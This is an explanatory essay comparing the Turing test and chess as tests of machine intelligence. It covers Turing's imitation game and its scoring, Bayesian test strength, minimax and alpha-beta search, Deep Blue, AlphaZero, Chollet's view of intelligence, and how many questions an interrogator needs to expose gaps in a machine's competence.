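# Conversation and chess as tests of machine intelligence

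## The two tests and what makes a test of intelligence strong

Conversation and chess are two long-standing tests of machine intelligence. The conversational test is the imitation game, usually called the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine and a person both answer typed questions, and a questioner tries to work out which is which. Chess attracted the first computer scientists in the same years because people generally thought that playing it well required thinking. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in experiments in 2025 and 2026 several language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a given passage) passed as human in typed conversation.

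Many people think open-ended conversation is a better test of machine intelligence than chess. Whether they are right depends partly on what each test involves and partly on what makes one test of intelligence better than another.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator questions a hidden man and woman, whom Turing called "witnesses", knows them only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. They all communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text down a wire), so that the interrogator can't recognize the witnesses by their voices. Then a machine takes the man's place. Later in the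 paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and researchers now usually have the interrogator choose between a machine and a human of either sex.

Typed text also keeps appearance and physical ability out of the test. Turing did not want to mark a machine down for failing at beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, so the interrogator may ask about such things but cannot demand a demonstration. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, recounts a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing said that the judge could ask "anything" and that the machine could use tricks to seem more human. He also described a simpler version there, in which a jury questions one hidden party at a time. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Turing as saying that a real man must sometimes take the machine's place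 because jurors could otherwise say "machine" every time without thinking.

Turing's criterion for success was whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with the machine as with the man who pretends to be a woman. In his introduction to the paper, Jack Copeland defends the reading that the rounds between man and woman set the pass mark. If interrogators went wrong in 30% of those rounds, the machine would need to mislead them in about 30% of its own. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) score the game this way in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Shieber takes the standard to be that the judge does no better than chance, which means errors in about half the rounds. A machine can pass on one reading and fail on the other, and Turing's wording favours Copeland's. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) adds that the test is one of indistinguishability, not misidentification. Taken strictly,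 this means that a machine that interrogators picked as the human in nine rounds out of ten would also be distinguishable from people, because they picked it too often.

Turing also made a forecast that people have often mistaken for the pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, say that the figure is not part of the criterion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the length of the game as settings that an experimenter can adjust. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled 33% of the judges. Temtsin and colleagues trace the announcement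 to a misreading of the forecast and point out that Turing set no time limit. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing thought it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in a game with no questions barred.

### Chess

Chess is a much easier test to explain, because the machine simply plays and wins, loses or draws. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950), the American engineer who founded information theory, called chess an ideal problem to start with because its rules sharply define both the allowed moves and the goal, checkmate. Both players see the whole board and know every earlier move, which Shannon called "perfect information". Chance plays no part once the players have settled who moves first. Every game must end after a finite number of moves, and the position on the board determines the result, regardless of any judge's opinion. Shannon also argued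 that, since people believed skilful chess took thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to accept that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

A clear result is an advantage in a test, and the imitation game's result is fairly clear. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett compares Turing's test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement about whether the ball went in into an indisputable one. But a test can have a clear result and still lack what psychologists call validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it sets out to measure. A chess result leaves no doubt about who won, but the rules of chess cannot settle how much the win reveals about the winner's intelligence.

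### When a pass is good evidence

"Broad intelligence" here means the ability to understand and solve problems across many unrelated subjects, including unfamiliar ones. A strong test of it is one that a system without broad intelligence is very unlikely to pass. Two rates determine how much a pass reveals: how often broadly intelligent systems pass, and how often all other systems do. Probability theory (Bayes' rule, in its form for odds) combines them:

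$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{broadly intelligent})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not broadly intelligent})}$$

Suppose that 90% of broadly intelligent systems pass each of two tests, while 45% of other systems pass the first and only 2% pass the second. A pass on the first test doubles the odds that a system is broadly intelligent (90/45), and a pass on the second multiplies them by 45 (90/2). Someone who began by giving a system one chance in ten of being broadly intelligent (odds of 1 to 9) would raise that to about 18% after a pass on the first test, or about 83% after a pass on the second. The second test is stronger only because fewer systems pass it without being broadly intelligent.

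Passing even the strong test does not by itself prove that a system has broad intelligence. An observer who put the chance at one in a thousand before the test would raise it to only about 4% after a pass. The rate of false passes also depends on which systems take the test. Once engineers build programs to pass it, more programs without broad intelligence are likely to pass, so a strong test may become weak even if its rules stay the same. This can happen with both chess and conversation.

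The imitation game has no single strength in this sense. Turing never said how much a given level of success should raise anyone's confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that would depend on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and of the human witness, and the number of separate sessions. Five minutes of questioning by a novice and a full day of questioning by a panel of experts are both imitation games, and their rates of false passes could easily differ as much as the invented 45% and 2%.

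Repeating the test makes a lucky pass less likely. Shieber considers a machine that can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, and shows that its chance of doing so on more than three quarters of a random sample of *k* of them is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 and around 1 in 10^27 for a sample of 1,000. Repetition does not help against a trick that works on most interrogators, because the trick will keep working in later rounds.

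Some philosophers, including Ned Block and John Searle, object that a machine could in principle behave in all the right ways and still lack intelligence. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that this objection applies to any test that looks only at outward behaviour. It therefore gives chess no advantage over conversation. The objection also concerns whether passing a test logically guarantees intelligence, which is a stricter standard than whether passing is good evidence of it.

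A test can be strong even if many intelligent beings fail it. If 30% of broadly intelligent systems pass a test and only 0.5% of the rest do, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is broadly intelligent by 60, which makes it better evidence than a pass in the earlier example. A failure is weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds by only about 0.7. Turing accepted this about his own game. He granted that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but differ so much from a person that the interrogator spots it at once. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. Copeland compares success in the game to spontaneous breathing, which shows that a person is alive, though someone who does not breathe spontaneously may be alive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example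 of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Failure at chess is also weak evidence, since many clever people play it badly.

### Conversation as a medium, imitation as a way of scoring

The imitation game uses conversation as its medium and scores the machine by whether the interrogator takes it for a human. This report calls that method imitation scoring. Either the medium or the scoring can be changed without changing the other. The alternative to imitation scoring is competence scoring, which grades answers by whether they are correct or useful, regardless of who gave them.

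Turing used other combinations himself. In a 1948 report, he described an imitation game in which the players exchange chess moves instead of sentences. A rather poor player faces either another rather poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand, and has to tell which. Turing thought this might be quite difficult, and added that he had tried a version of the experiment. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines the report in detail. In the 1950 paper, Turing also pointed out that examiners already use conversation without the human rival. In an oral examination, they question a candidate to find out whether he really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

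| | Imitation scoring | Competence scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | The imitation game of 1950 | An oral examination |
| **Chess** | Turing's experiment of 1948 | An ordinary game of chess |

Most comparisons of the Turing test with chess set the top left of this table against the bottom right, so they change both the medium and the scoring. An objection to imitation scoring then looks like an objection to conversation. The clearest example is arithmetic, where Turing expected a well-prepared machine to make deliberate mistakes, as perfect accuracy would give it away. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, complains more generally that the Turing test discourages highly intelligent behaviour because the computer must avoid seeming inhumanly smart. That is a fair criticism of imitation scoring but not of conversation, since an oral examiner would give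 the machine credit for the right answer.

Imitation scoring also depends on the judge. Proudfoot has argued, in work that *Normality and the Turing Test* discusses, that the imitation game evaluates the observer's reaction to the machine rather than the machine's behaviour as such. Competence scoring depends less on the judge, but someone still has to tell good answers from bad ones, and competent examiners disagree on many subjects. A chess game doesn't need this kind of judgement because the rules determine the result.

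### The argument for conversation

Turing did not take a side between the two activities. At the end of the 1950 paper he asked where to begin in building machines that could compete with people intellectually. Many favoured something abstract like chess, he wrote, while others would give a machine good sense organs and teach it English. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. He was writing about where to start construction, though, and a good first project need not make a good test. The case for conversation as the stronger test rests on four premises, and it can be made with either kind of scoring:

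1. A conversation can turn to almost any subject, so a system that does well in one needs ability across many subjects. Chess poses problems of a single kind.
2. Nobody can list in advance everything that a speaker might say next, so a designer cannot prepare a reply to each possibility. In chess the rules fix the legal moves in every position.
3. People already judge one another's intelligence by talking, and the practice works well enough to rely on.
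4. Games reward narrow specialisation. A program can play chess superbly by methods that are of no use for anything else.

Conclusion: success in open-ended conversation is stronger evidence of broad intelligence than success at chess or a similar board game.

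## How machines mastered chess without general ability

The claim that games reward narrow specialisation rests mostly on the history of computer chess. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since around 2000, without the broad abilities that some early researchers expected them to need.

### What researchers expected

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who developed an early chess program in the 1950s, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, but it took forty.

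Their hopes were based on what chess demands of people. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes a list that Newell drew up in 1973 from psychological studies of players. The list includes reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. It was natural to suppose that a machine would need all of these if good human players did.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, compared chess with *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists breed in the laboratory. McCarthy (1989) credited the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, and thought he had probably made it in 1966, during a year-long computer chess match by telegraph between Stanford University and an institute in Moscow. Ensmenger explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that researchers who repeated the phrase seem to have meant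 that chess was simple, familiar experimental material that could teach them about more complex systems. This claim is more modest than Newell, Shaw and Simon's, because chess could be worth studying even if a machine that won at it had no broad intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the boldest guess in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry. If he had been right, chess would have been an extremely strong test of general intelligence.

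### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A program could in principle choose a move by working through every continuation to the end of the game, but Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 of them, far too many to search. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and giving each resulting position an approximate score. His example of a scoring formula, or evaluation function, gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn that is badly placed in certain ways and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's, so White wants a high score and Black a low one.

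The program must also allow for the opponent's choices. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The scores below are invented, but the worst outcomes in the last column match an example in Shannon's paper.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worst for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +3 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| **B** | −7 | +4 | +2 | −7 |
| **C** | +5 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

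Move C could lead to +8, the best score in the table, but only if Black blunders. A competent opponent would choose the second reply and leave White at −6. The procedure known as minimax therefore takes the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White chooses:

$$\max\big(\min(3,1,6),\ \min(-7,4,2),\ \min(5,-6,8)\big) = \max(1,-7,-6) = 1$$

White plays A, which guarantees at least +1. A deeper search works back from the last positions to the present one, alternating between minimum and maximum in the same way.

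Minimax scores all nine positions here. Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers invented independently, reaches the same decision after scoring only six. Scoring all three replies to A shows that White can guarantee +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse. B must therefore be worse than A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +5, which doesn't rule C out, but the second gives −6, so the program skips the third. Alpha is the best score that White can already guarantee and beta is the best that Black can, although only alpha matters in a tree this small.

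The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it took B first, then C, then A, each move would turn out better than the last and it would have to score all nine positions. Ordinary chess programs therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. With *b* moves available at every turn and a search that runs for an even number *d* of turns, minimax scores *b*^*d* positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores only

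$$2b^{d/2} - 1$$

With 30 possible moves at every turn and three turns for each player, the procedure evaluates 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. Only its list of legal moves and its scores are specific to chess.

### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon described two ways to use a search of this kind. His type A strategy follows every line of play to the same depth. He expected it to be slow, because looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a million positions a second. He also expected it to play badly, because it would often stop in the middle of an exchange. If it stops just after White's queen takes Black's, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

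The type B strategy drops lines that look pointless and follows checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet enough to score, looking at least two moves ahead and at most about ten. Human experts play more like this. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In the example Shannon reproduced, the master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all.

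According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, early programmers favoured type B, but in the 1970s faster computers and more efficient search made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some selection added. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins (2017) thinks that work on type B would have revealed more about machine intelligence. Shannon had advised against designing the machine "in our own image". He argued that computers were fast and accurate but poor at analysis and at recognising patterns, so they should rely more on "brutal calculation" than people do.

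### Deep Blue

Deep Blue followed that advice on a very large scale. It grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s on a machine called Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team then moved to IBM. The 1997 version of Deep Blue ran on 30 processors with 480 chips designed for chess, and could search about 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, that comes to 36 billion positions, compared with the 44 that de Groot's master looked at. The machine also contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its evaluation function considered some 8,000 features of a position, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

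Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won his first match against IBM's Deep Blue in 1996. IBM doubled the machine's processing power, and in May 1997 Deep Blue won the six-game rematch by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Hofstadter had given up his guess by then. When Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, he told reporters that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that it didn't, The Spokesman-Review reported. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that the machine could not learn or answer a beginner's question, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. It could only produce a next move "of extraordinary quality". Davis thought Hofstadter was still right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the 1996 match by stepping back from the game and working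 out where the machine was weak. But a faster machine of the same kind beat Kasparov a year later.

Kasparov said Deep Blue "was only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". As the loser, he had an obvious reason to belittle the machine, but Kasparov (2010) also recalled that AI researchers were dismayed, even as they enjoyed the attention, because they had hoped for a machine with human creativity and intuition and got one that won by "brute number-crunching force". McCarthy was also disappointed. In a 1997 review, he compared computer chess to a genetics that had spent its efforts since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing. He wrote that such a field would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

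The American philosopher Daniel Dennett considered chess obsolete as a test of machine intelligence after Kasparov's defeat. In a lecture in Maastricht on 8 October 1997, published in the computer chess periodical *ICCA Journal* (Dennett, 1997), he looked for a "sword-in-the-stone test", named after the legend in which only the rightful king can pull out the sword. He contrasted chess with an unrestricted Turing test, which he expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future. Language models passed versions of the Turing test 28 years later, so his forecast for conversation needs the same scrutiny as the older forecasts for chess.

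A test does not become obsolete just because a machine passes it. In 1997, hardly anyone concluded that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, though someone who fully trusted Hofstadter's guess could have. People knew roughly how it chose its moves, and nothing in that process could have written a letter or planned a holiday. Deep Blue had clearly passed the test without general intelligence, and other engineers could learn from it how to build more machines that did the same.

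One objection is that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. AI historian Pamela McCorduck complained that each time someone got a computer to do something clever, critics answered "that's not thinking". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) also noted how many people rushed to deny that the machine was intelligent, and admitted that only a year earlier he had told his students such a victory was many years away. Chollet replies to McCorduck that playing chess very well is evidence of general intelligence in a person, who must have used it to learn the game, but not in a program. Deep Blue's engineers supplied the intelligence, and the machine contained the result of their work.

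### AlphaZero

By 2017, engineers no longer had to supply chess knowledge. AlphaZero, a program that the London company DeepMind presented that year, started with the rules and learned everything else by playing against itself.

It contains a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. For any position the network produces a probability for each move (**p**) and a forecast of the result (*v*), on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. To choose a move during training, the program simulates 800 continuations, steering towards moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, while still trying some it has neglected. It then picks a move in proportion to how often the simulations tried it. At the end of the game, the rules give the actual result (*z*), and the program adjusts the network's numbers (*θ*)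 to reduce this quantity:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network forecasts the wrong result. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that were frequent in the simulations, and **π** lists those frequencies. The last discourages extreme settings, and *c* controls how strongly. The simulations usually produce better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by copying them, and a better network then improves the next simulations.

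AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, after four hours of training. It trained for nine hours in total, on 44 million games, and the training was this fast in large part because 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games. Silver and colleagues then played the two programs against each other 100 times. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network narrowed the search to promising lines. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six.

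Kasparov thought more highly of this line of work than of Deep Blue. According to Collins, he found AlphaGo, a Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, a more interesting project than any of the top chess machines. In a 2018 editorial on AlphaZero, Kasparov argued that chess still had a role as "a laboratory of cognition".

### What the methods need

Deep Blue and AlphaZero have little in common in how they judge a position, but both rely on three features of chess.

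The rules of chess determine exactly what position follows each move. A program can therefore simulate billions of continuations accurately without playing an opponent.

The rules of chess fix the set of legal moves, typically about 30 in a position. AlphaZero's network has 4,672 outputs for chess, enough to encode every move the rules could ever allow, and the program sets the outputs for illegal moves to zero. McCarthy observed that chess programs depend on the limited number of moves in each position.

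**An unambiguous win signal.** Because the rules settle every result, nobody has to judge the 44 million practice games.

Ordinary conversation lacks the fixed rules, limited set of moves and clear result of a chess game. Suppose a program has to answer a woman who has just said that she is thinking of leaving her job. No rule determines what she will say next, which may depend on things she has never mentioned. The program can't list every reply open to it. When the conversation ends, nothing indicates who won, or even whether there was anything to win, and she might feel better for an hour and then make a terrible decision.

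Developers can find partial substitutes. A language model could play the woman's part in the imitation game, but a program that practised on it would learn what works on the model, which may not work on her. People can rate replies, though they disagree and can prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. A computer can check the answers in some exchanges, such as those about arithmetic. The interrogator's verdict is a win signal, but a person has to supply it. One interrogator would need about 420 years without a break to judge 44 million five-minute conversations.

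A program also does not always need a simulator to look ahead. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go while looking ahead with its own learned predictions instead of the rules. But it still practised in games that followed the rules exactly and ended in a definite result.

The methods that mastered chess cannot simply be applied to conversation, but a quite different method might produce good conversation without broad intelligence. Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, which requires neither a simulator nor a list of moves.

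### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chess misled many people because skill at it usually comes with other abilities in humans. Boyd-Graber argues in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* that if a test uses a task that merely correlates with intelligence, such as chess, someone can fairly easily build a machine that does only that task. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explains why by separating skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he defines intelligence as that efficiency. Testing for it means measuring how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, taking into account what its designers built into it, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it or its designers had met before.

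On this account, designers can produce skill without intelligence either by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying practice, as with AlphaZero. To show how far practice can go, Chollet imagines a program that only stores situations along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored with the most similar one. With enough examples, such a program could do well at any video game, since the game itself can generate as many as needed. It would still be helpless in a different game. Chollet thought in 2019 that the neural networks of the day worked in much the same way. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

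AlphaZero practiced on 44 million games, about 200 times the 219,000 that a person would play at ten games a day for sixty years. This comparison slightly understates human experience, because it leaves out the years a beginner has already spent dealing with space, objects and rivals. But with a gap that large, equal skill at chess is weak evidence of equal ability to learn.

Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet's conclusion is also stronger than a tester needs, because a strong test only has to make false passes rare. Chess no longer met that standard once Deep Blue's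 engineers found a way for a machine to play top-level chess without broad intelligence. AlphaZero's engineers later found a different way.

These problems with chess don't automatically make conversation a better test. One of Chollet's examples of skill without general ability is a chatbot whose programmer has written an answer to every expected question, and he rejects the Turing test because it depends on unreliable human judges. Language models also get enormous practice from their training text. Anyone who discounts AlphaZero's chess because it practised on 44 million games has to ask whether to discount a language model's conversation for the same reason.

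### How narrow AlphaZero was

Deep Blue was narrow, since its chips could do nothing but chess. AlphaZero is harder to call narrow, because Silver and colleagues applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes. At shogi, AlphaZero beat the champion program Elmo in 90 games out of 100, with two draws and eight losses, and at Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40. Shogi is much more complex than chess, because captured pieces change sides and can return to the board, and Go has almost nothing in common with either.

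Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with a form of general learning, limited to three games, and adds that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Part of the reason is that the games have different formats. The chess network takes in an eight-by-eight board and outputs moves for pieces, whereas Go players put stones on a nineteen-by-nineteen board, so the chess network could not take a Go position as input. A person who already plays chess can learn the rules of Go in a few minutes and play badly but sensibly.

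Whether the charge of narrowness holds depends on whether it applies to the trained player or to the method that produced it. Each player was as narrow as Deep Blue, or nearly as narrow, but the method was general across board games with no hidden information or chance. A win at chess shows only what one trained player can do, so researchers had to try the method on other games to learn that it would also master Go.

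AlphaZero's method has since been used outside board games, where Chollet could find no use for it in 2019. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used it to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), after researchers recast the problem as a single-player game. In 2024 AlphaProof applied a related method to mathematical proofs written in a formal language. These are serious problems, which makes it harder to dismiss AlphaZero's approach as a chess trick. Their most relevant similarity to chess is that a computer can work out exactly what each step leads to and check whether the final result is correct.

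## The range of subjects a conversation can reach

A win at chess is evidence of skill at chess, whereas a conversation can move from chess to poetry to a neighbour's divorce in a few minutes. The first premise in the case for conversation as a test is that a machine can't keep up unless it is capable in many subjects.

### Answers to whatever anyone says

The idea is much older than computers. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people and gave two ways to tell them from real ones. The first was language. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, even in response to a touch, but not one that gave "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", which he thought the dullest person could do. The second was range of action.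 He allowed that a machine might do some things better than people, but expected it to fail at others, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason was "a universal instrument".

Deep Blue is very close to what Descartes expected of a machine. No single answer in his language test has to be clever, since even a dull person can pass. The test is hard for a machine because it must respond sensibly to whatever is said to it. Descartes was confident that no machine would ever do this. But if he was right that only a thinking thing could, then a machine that did would be evidence that machines can think.

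Turing illustrated the same range with three sample questions. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. The interrogator then describes a chess position with three pieces on the board, and after 15 seconds the witness finds the checkmating move. Turing thought a tester could use questions and answers to introduce almost any field of human endeavour.

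The chess question shows that conversation can test a wider range of subjects than chess. An interrogator can set a chess problem during a conversation, or even play a whole game by typing the moves, as people have long done by post. A chess player can't use a move to ask the opponent about a sonnet unless the two have agreed on a code that turns moves into letters, in which case they are having a conversation.

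A conversation can raise a subject without testing it well. Turing's chess problem takes one move to solve, and a beginner might find it. His witness also declines to write the sonnet. Under imitation scoring the refusal does not count against it, because many people would also refuse, but an oral examiner would give it no marks. A machine could therefore pass as human and still be very bad at chess, so a match would be a better test of how well it plays.

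### Why a short conversation might be enough

No interrogator can ask about everything, so the premise depends on inferring a general ability from a few good answers. Dennett believed that Turing relied on an assumption to make this inference, and in a 1985 chapter, "Can Machines Think?", he named it the "quick-probe assumption". It holds that anything able to win the imitation game could also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

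Dennett explained the idea with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dumpling for lunch. A city that has all of these almost certainly has a great deal else, though they are not what makes it great. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, so the test works only as long as nobody builds a town to pass it.

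Firschein (1986) briefly summarizes Dennett's chapter in *Turing Tests*, written for an early online mailing list. According to this summary, Dennett concludes that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that "cheapened versions" of it are everywhere.

In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad ranks tests by how much of a person's ability they cover. The lowest level consists of "toy" models, which reproduce a fragment of what people can do, and chess is one of his examples. The next level, T2, is a pen pal that can exchange letters about anything. T3 is a robot that can also do everything a person does with eyes and hands. Two further levels require the machine to match people internally as well, first in how its nervous system works and then in what it is made of. Harnad thinks these two levels are stricter than anyone needs.

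Harnad argues that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of an ability than to produce the whole, because anything that produces the whole must produce the fragment too. Deep Blue and AlphaZero, for example, can play chess but can't correspond as a pen pal. If he is right, fewer kinds of system can pass the broader test, so false passes should be rarer, though not necessarily rare.

A five-minute chat is also a fragment, however. Harnad insists that the pen pal must be able to correspond with many different people for a lifetime. He dismisses passing in a single evening, and he considers fooling 70% of people once scientifically meaningless. His argument therefore supports a test that would take decades, and the shorter versions need some other justification.

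### How many questions it takes to find a gap

Sampling can supply part of that support. Suppose that a machine is incompetent in a share *f* of all subjects. An interrogator picks *n* questions at random, perhaps by opening an encyclopedia at random each time, and any question from a weak subject exposes the machine. The chance that all the questions miss the gap is

$$(1-f)^n$$

| Share of subjects in which the machine is incompetent | 5 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
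|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| **5%** | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| **20%** | 33% | 1.2% | 1 in 5 billion |
| **90%** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^100 |

A machine that is incompetent in a fifth of subjects gets through five questions a third of the time, but it gets through twenty only about once in 87 attempts. A machine competent in only one subject out of ten has almost no chance of getting through even five. Chess games test only chess, so after a thousand of them *n* is still zero for every other subject, and the chance of missing a gap there is still 100%.

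Small gaps are much harder to find. It takes 299 random questions to bring the chance of missing a gap that covers 1% of subjects below 5%. Missing such a gap may not matter much, since a machine that copes with 99% of subjects is broad by any reasonable standard, and every human is ignorant of far more than 1% of them. "Incompetent" therefore has to mean something worse than ordinary ignorance. A person who can't write sonnets, for example, is not incompetent in this sense, because they still know what a poem is and can say why one is hard to write.

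The calculation also assumes that a single question is enough to expose a weakness, but a machine might avoid exposure by declining to answer, as Turing's witness did when asked for a sonnet. If a machine with *f* = 0.2 evades half the questions on its weak subjects and the interrogator lets the evasions pass, each question has only a one in ten chance of exposing it. Its chance of surviving twenty questions then rises from 1.2% to about 12%.

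Following up on weak answers recovers nearly all of that loss. Suppose the interrogator notices any evasive answer and spends every remaining question on the same subject, each with an even chance of exposing the machine. The machine's chance of surviving all twenty questions falls to about 1.5%. Shieber points out more generally that judges can base new questions on earlier answers, which in theory can cut the rate of error dramatically compared with independent random questions. Chess players do something similar when they steer the game towards positions that an opponent handles badly, as Kasparov did against Deep Blue in 1996, but they can choose only among chess positions.

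All this depends on the interrogator recognising a weak answer. A machine that is fluently and confidently wrong gives the interrogator no reason to press further, especially on a subject they know little about.

Questions that cluster on familiar topics weaken the test more. If fifteen of the twenty questions cover topics the machine's designers prepared for, only five sample everything else, and the chance of missing a 20% gap goes back up to 33%. If all twenty cover prepared topics, the test is certain to miss the gap. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to inspecting a school. The pupils answer brilliantly on eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. Then the inspector learns that the principal had expected these questions and the whole school had studied nothing else for three years. The pupils clearly have some ability, but the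 inspector can no longer judge their general education.

The essay contrasts this with a machine for tracking rats across a city, whose designers had never heard of the Turing test. If that machine passed, the result would be astonishing and very good evidence of intelligence, because nobody had prepared it for the questions.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a test covered a wide range of subjects. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the machine is known to handle well. The transcript looks just like that of a successful open test, and only the participants know that the questions were restricted. Even honest interrogators don't pick subjects at random. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) lists small talk about the other person's day and the weather among the kinds of question used in its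 experiments.

### A measure that counts every environment

The share *f* depends on how the tester divides the world into subjects. Chess could count as one subject, or its openings and endgames could count as two, and the same goes for law or cookery. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid drawing up such a list by including every task a computer could simulate and weighting each one by a fixed rule. They informally define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

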